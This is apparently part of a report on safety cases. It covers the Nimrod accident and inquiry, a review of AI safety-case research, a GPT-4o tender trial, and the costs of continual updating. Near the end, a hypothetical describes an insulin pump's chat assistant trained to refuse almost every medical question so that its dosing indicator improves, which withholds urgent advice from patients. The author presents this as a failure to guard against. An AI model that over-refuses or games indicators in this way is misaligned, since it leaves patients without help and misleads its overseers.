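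Hospitals have had more mixed results. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied health service teams that tried the method at several sites. According to THIS Institute's summary, the teams dealt fairly easily with risks confined to one part of a patient's care, but had no power to change the weaknesses in the organisation or the wider health system that caused other risks. Participants still valued the approach, but according to the summary, it needs rigorous evaluation before hospitals adopt it more widely.

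In HSE's survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, but that confidence is only useful if the safety case is sound.

### The Nimrod accident

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

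The Nimrod had a safety case that described it as safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and later became a judge, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, picks out four features:

- The ministry outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds.
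- Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew that it existed.
- Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.
- It left 40% of the risks open or without proper precautions, including the one that destroyed XV230.

The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is the strongest claim anyone has made for the value of a safety case in a particular accident, and it is somewhat persuasive, since fuel lines close to hot pipes are an obvious danger. But the investigators already knew where the fire had started, while an engineer in 2004 would have had to pick out that risk from all the others on an old and complicated aircraft.

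The faults extended beyond one manufacturer. Haddon-Cave points out that witnesses at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar complaints. They described safety cases that outside consultants wrote mainly to satisfy the regulations, and auditors who checked paperwork instead of what happened on the railway.

### Which faults would updating cure?

Haddon-Cave and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson have both criticized safety cases, and Hawkins groups their criticisms into three: confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact, and paperwork exercises. The Nimrod safety case had all three problems, and updating it would have helped with some more than others.

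The confirmation bias came from the aircraft's long record. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's account of the inquiry, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even if the fleet had gone all that time without a fatal fire, the 3/n rule would only put the risk of one below about 1 in 10 per year. More updates would not have corrected the assumption, because someone who believed it could have counted each further year without a crash as evidence of safety.

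Haddon-Cave also describes warning signs: fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. A living safety case would have given engineers a place to record the leaks, but somebody would still have had to ask whether the next one might reach a hot pipe. A living safety case therefore needs both a duty to look for evidence against its claims and a reviewer who gains nothing from a favourable answer.

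A safety argument written after a system is built comes too late to influence the original design. The Nimrod entered service decades before its safety case was written, so the case could only describe an existing aircraft, and admitting that something needed rebuilding meant an expensive repair. Updating a safety case can't change the original design, but it can help with later modifications if engineers revise the argument before making them. Risktec reports that the accident depended on three design flaws, which dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. A safety case in place by 1979 would have given engineers two chances to notice that a modification was bringing fuel and heat closer together.

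Updating helps most when a safety case has been left unrevised. The Nimrod aircraft aged, flew more often and stayed in service beyond their planned retirement. Haddon-Cave criticises military safety cases for describing old aircraft as designed, without considering wear and deterioration. Regular revision would add those facts. But an owner can revise the document every month without changing the aircraft. If 40% of the risks are open in January and the December version lists the same risks as open, the revisions have kept the document current without making the crew safer. An update improves safety only when someone must decide by a set date what to do about each open risk, and has the money and authority to do it.

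### Remedies from the inquiry and from York

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted the armed services to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and to keep them short, accessible, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. The Ministry of Defence still calls them safety cases, and a new name alone would probably have changed little. Involving maintainers is a stronger remedy, because they knew about the leaks.

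John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York advised the inquiry that the owner of an old system should start from how people use it now, find the hazards, and decide which ones most need work, rather than reconstruct the safety case it should have had when it was new. They would also change the top claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled", and list any risks that aren't yet controlled. This suits a living safety case, since an owner can admit an open risk without contradicting the top claim.

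Kelly also warned of the "apologetic" safety case, which explains why a system that doesn't quite work as intended is acceptable anyway. Frequent updating makes such a case easier to write, because each time operating data contradicts a claim, the author can add a reason why the contradiction doesn't matter. After enough revisions, the safety case may consist largely of these reasons. To check for this, a reviewer could count how many of the last 20 challenges led to a change in the system and how many led only to new text.

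Hawkins's remedy is for a safety case's author to develop one level of the argument about risk, then look for ways it could be wrong. The author can respond to each doubt in five ways: rebut it, change the system or the argument, show why the evidence deserves confidence, add an argument about how people operate the system, or set up monitoring. The author starts the next level only after acting on these doubts. People who didn't help write the case then review it, and the owner keeps monitoring and updating it until the system is retired. While engineers assess a new challenge, the owner may have to restrict or stop the system.

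The method also keeps the argument about hazards separate from supporting material, such as the qualifications of the engineers. If the Nimrod's safety case had been written this way, a reader could have gone straight to the risk of fire in one part of the fuselage and seen that nothing there would put a fire out.

This method addresses each of the three faults sensibly, but Hawkins has demonstrated it only on the simplified insulin pump and leaves trials on more complex systems, and by independent developers, to further work. An author checking an argument they have just written may also miss the same faults they missed while writing it, so the method depends heavily on the independent review.

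### 112 studies and 200 invented tenders

Lee and colleagues reviewed the research on safety cases for AI. They searched four digital libraries and followed references from other papers, and kept 112 studies published by August 2025. Most of the safety cases they found make conditional claims and support them with tests. They found three common weaknesses:

- Authors claim that a system is no worse than something else without saying how safe the other thing is, or how much worse would be too much.
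- They often don't say how recent, independent or repeatable the evidence is.
- At most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring and management decisions after release.

The last figure amounts to about 11 studies, which is very little evidence on how AI safety cases work once a system is running. We can't tell from the review whether the work in those studies prevented any harm, because Lee and colleagues studied how people construct safety cases. They also excluded discussion papers and surveys that offered no solution. That suits a search for reusable methods, but it favours researchers who propose a method over those who report that one didn't help.

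In their own case study of government tenders, Lee and colleagues gave 200 synthetic tenders to a pair of humans and to a human working with GPT-4o. The two humans disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and the human and GPT-4o disagreed in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the new process.

The difference is too small to show whether the new process is better or worse. On 200 tenders, 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If the two sets of results are independent, they are compatible with the new process being anywhere from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse, and at the worse end the inconsistency rate would have doubled.

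The 5% acceptance limit might not have caught such a doubling. It applies to the difference between the two processes, which Lee and colleagues give as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. The second figure is the new process's own rate. The table shows how much the result changes depending on which figure they meant.

| Meaning of the 5% limit | Result in the trial | If the new rate had been 7.9% |
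|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed rise above the human rate of 3.0% | −0.2 points: pass | 4.9 points: pass |
| Largest allowed rate for the new process | 2.8%: pass | 7.9%: fail |

On the first reading, the allowed increase is larger than the starting rate, so a process with more than two and a half times as many inconsistencies would count as no worse. A limit of one percentage point would be more meaningful, but a test would need about 3,600 tenders to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good process meets it.

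Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Two reviewers can agree on an unfair score, and a disagreement may be the only sign that one of them has noticed a problem. Above all, the trial didn't test updating. Nobody replaced the model, revised a claim or checked whether a decline would show up in the safety case. The trial is evidence that people can fill in Lee and colleagues' template for a realistic task.

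### What continual updating costs

Updating a safety case takes time from people who could be doing other safety work. The nine practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found safety cases useful for discussing risks across disciplines, but complained of poor tools, weak links to the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced people. When one of a pump maker's two experienced people spends a year revising the safety case, the revisions are worthwhile only if they prevent more harm than a year of extra testing would, and nobody has measured whether such revisions do.

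Continual updating can also go wrong in ways that leave the owner worse informed than before.

#### Too much evidence to review

Lee and colleagues list an overload of operating data as one of the main obstacles to dynamic safety cases. Suppose the pump maker's safety case rests on 300 pieces of evidence and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one. A full check would take 150 hours, so doing one every month would be a full-time job. Under pressure, the engineer would probably start to approve items without reading them.

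Haddon-Cave recommends giving most attention to the hazards that could kill people, whereas military safety cases had often treated trivial and catastrophic hazards alike. Hawkins would hide settled doubts from the main view but keep them available on request. The Nimrod shows the harm that bulky safety cases can do, but no trial has tested either remedy. Haddon-Cave's approach also carries a risk, because an owner has to know which hazards are serious before deciding what to skip.

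#### Alarms that people ignore

Engineers who get too many false alarms learn to dismiss real ones. People can also get used to true warnings if nothing terrible follows the first few, as happened with the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The usual proposal is to set the response and its deadline in advance. OpenAI's guidelines go further and call for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

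Doing nothing was the mistake with the leaks, and an automatic pause removes that option. A pause is harder to apply to a system people depend on, and OpenAI has published no results showing that its rule prevents incidents. An owner could at least test the response by inserting a realistic false reading a few times a year and recording who notices and what they do.

#### Versions that nobody has read whole

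Reviewers usually look at what an update changed. Twelve updates a year make 66 pairs of changes, and a reviewer who examines each update alone considers none of those pairs.

Suppose one update lets the pump's chat assistant read a patient's glucose measurements. The reviewer approves it because a strict filter blocks dosing advice. Two months later, another team loosens the filter because it has been blocking harmless answers about meals. That team's reviewer approves the change, believing the assistant only repeats general information from the user's guide. Each approval relies on something the other change has removed, and the assistant can now give a patient personal dosing advice.

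Tracing links through the argument would catch this if someone had recorded both assumptions. Dividing the safety case into modules would also help, although Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say it is still an open question whether industry will widely adopt modular safety cases. The simplest precaution is for an independent reviewer to read the current version in full at set intervals and before any major change. Hawkins recommends independent review at project milestones. If a safety case is too long for one person to read, that is already a warning sign. Nobody has tested how often a full reading is worth the effort.

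#### Better indicators, worse safety

An owner under pressure to meet a limit may improve the measured result without improving safety. The pump maker could train its assistant to refuse almost every medical question. Dosing recommendations might fall from 6 in 2,000 test questions to 1, within the limit of 2. But if the assistant also stops telling patients with dangerously low blood sugar to eat something sweet, more of them may come to harm.

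The maker can guard against this by also measuring the opposite failure, such as refusals that leave a patient without urgent advice. It can also check whether injuries fall as the indicators improve, as UL 4600 recommends, and have someone outside the team choose the test questions. Haddon-Cave's complaint that auditors examined the process of writing safety cases instead of their substance is good evidence that the problem is real. The remedies rest mostly on common sense, and injuries may be too rare to show whether an indicator still predicts them.

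#### Small changes that add up

The Nimrod became dangerous through modifications made ten years apart, followed by more flying and an ageing airframe. A product that changes every month can go through a similar process much faster. If each monthly update may raise the failure rate by 5%, every update can pass its review and the rate will still be 80% higher after a year:

1.05¹² ≈ 1.80

After two years, it will be more than three times as high.

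The remedy is to compare each update with the version that the regulator or customer originally approved, as well as with the one before it. Denney and Pai's risk ratio does this for the taxiing aircraft. In this calculated example, relaxing two precautions raises the risk to fifteen times the baseline. Nobody has yet reported using the ratio to catch such drift in service. It also covers only the causes that the engineers included in their diagram. If nobody had listed fuel on a hot pipe as a cause of fire, a ratio for the Nimrod would have stayed the same through all three modifications.
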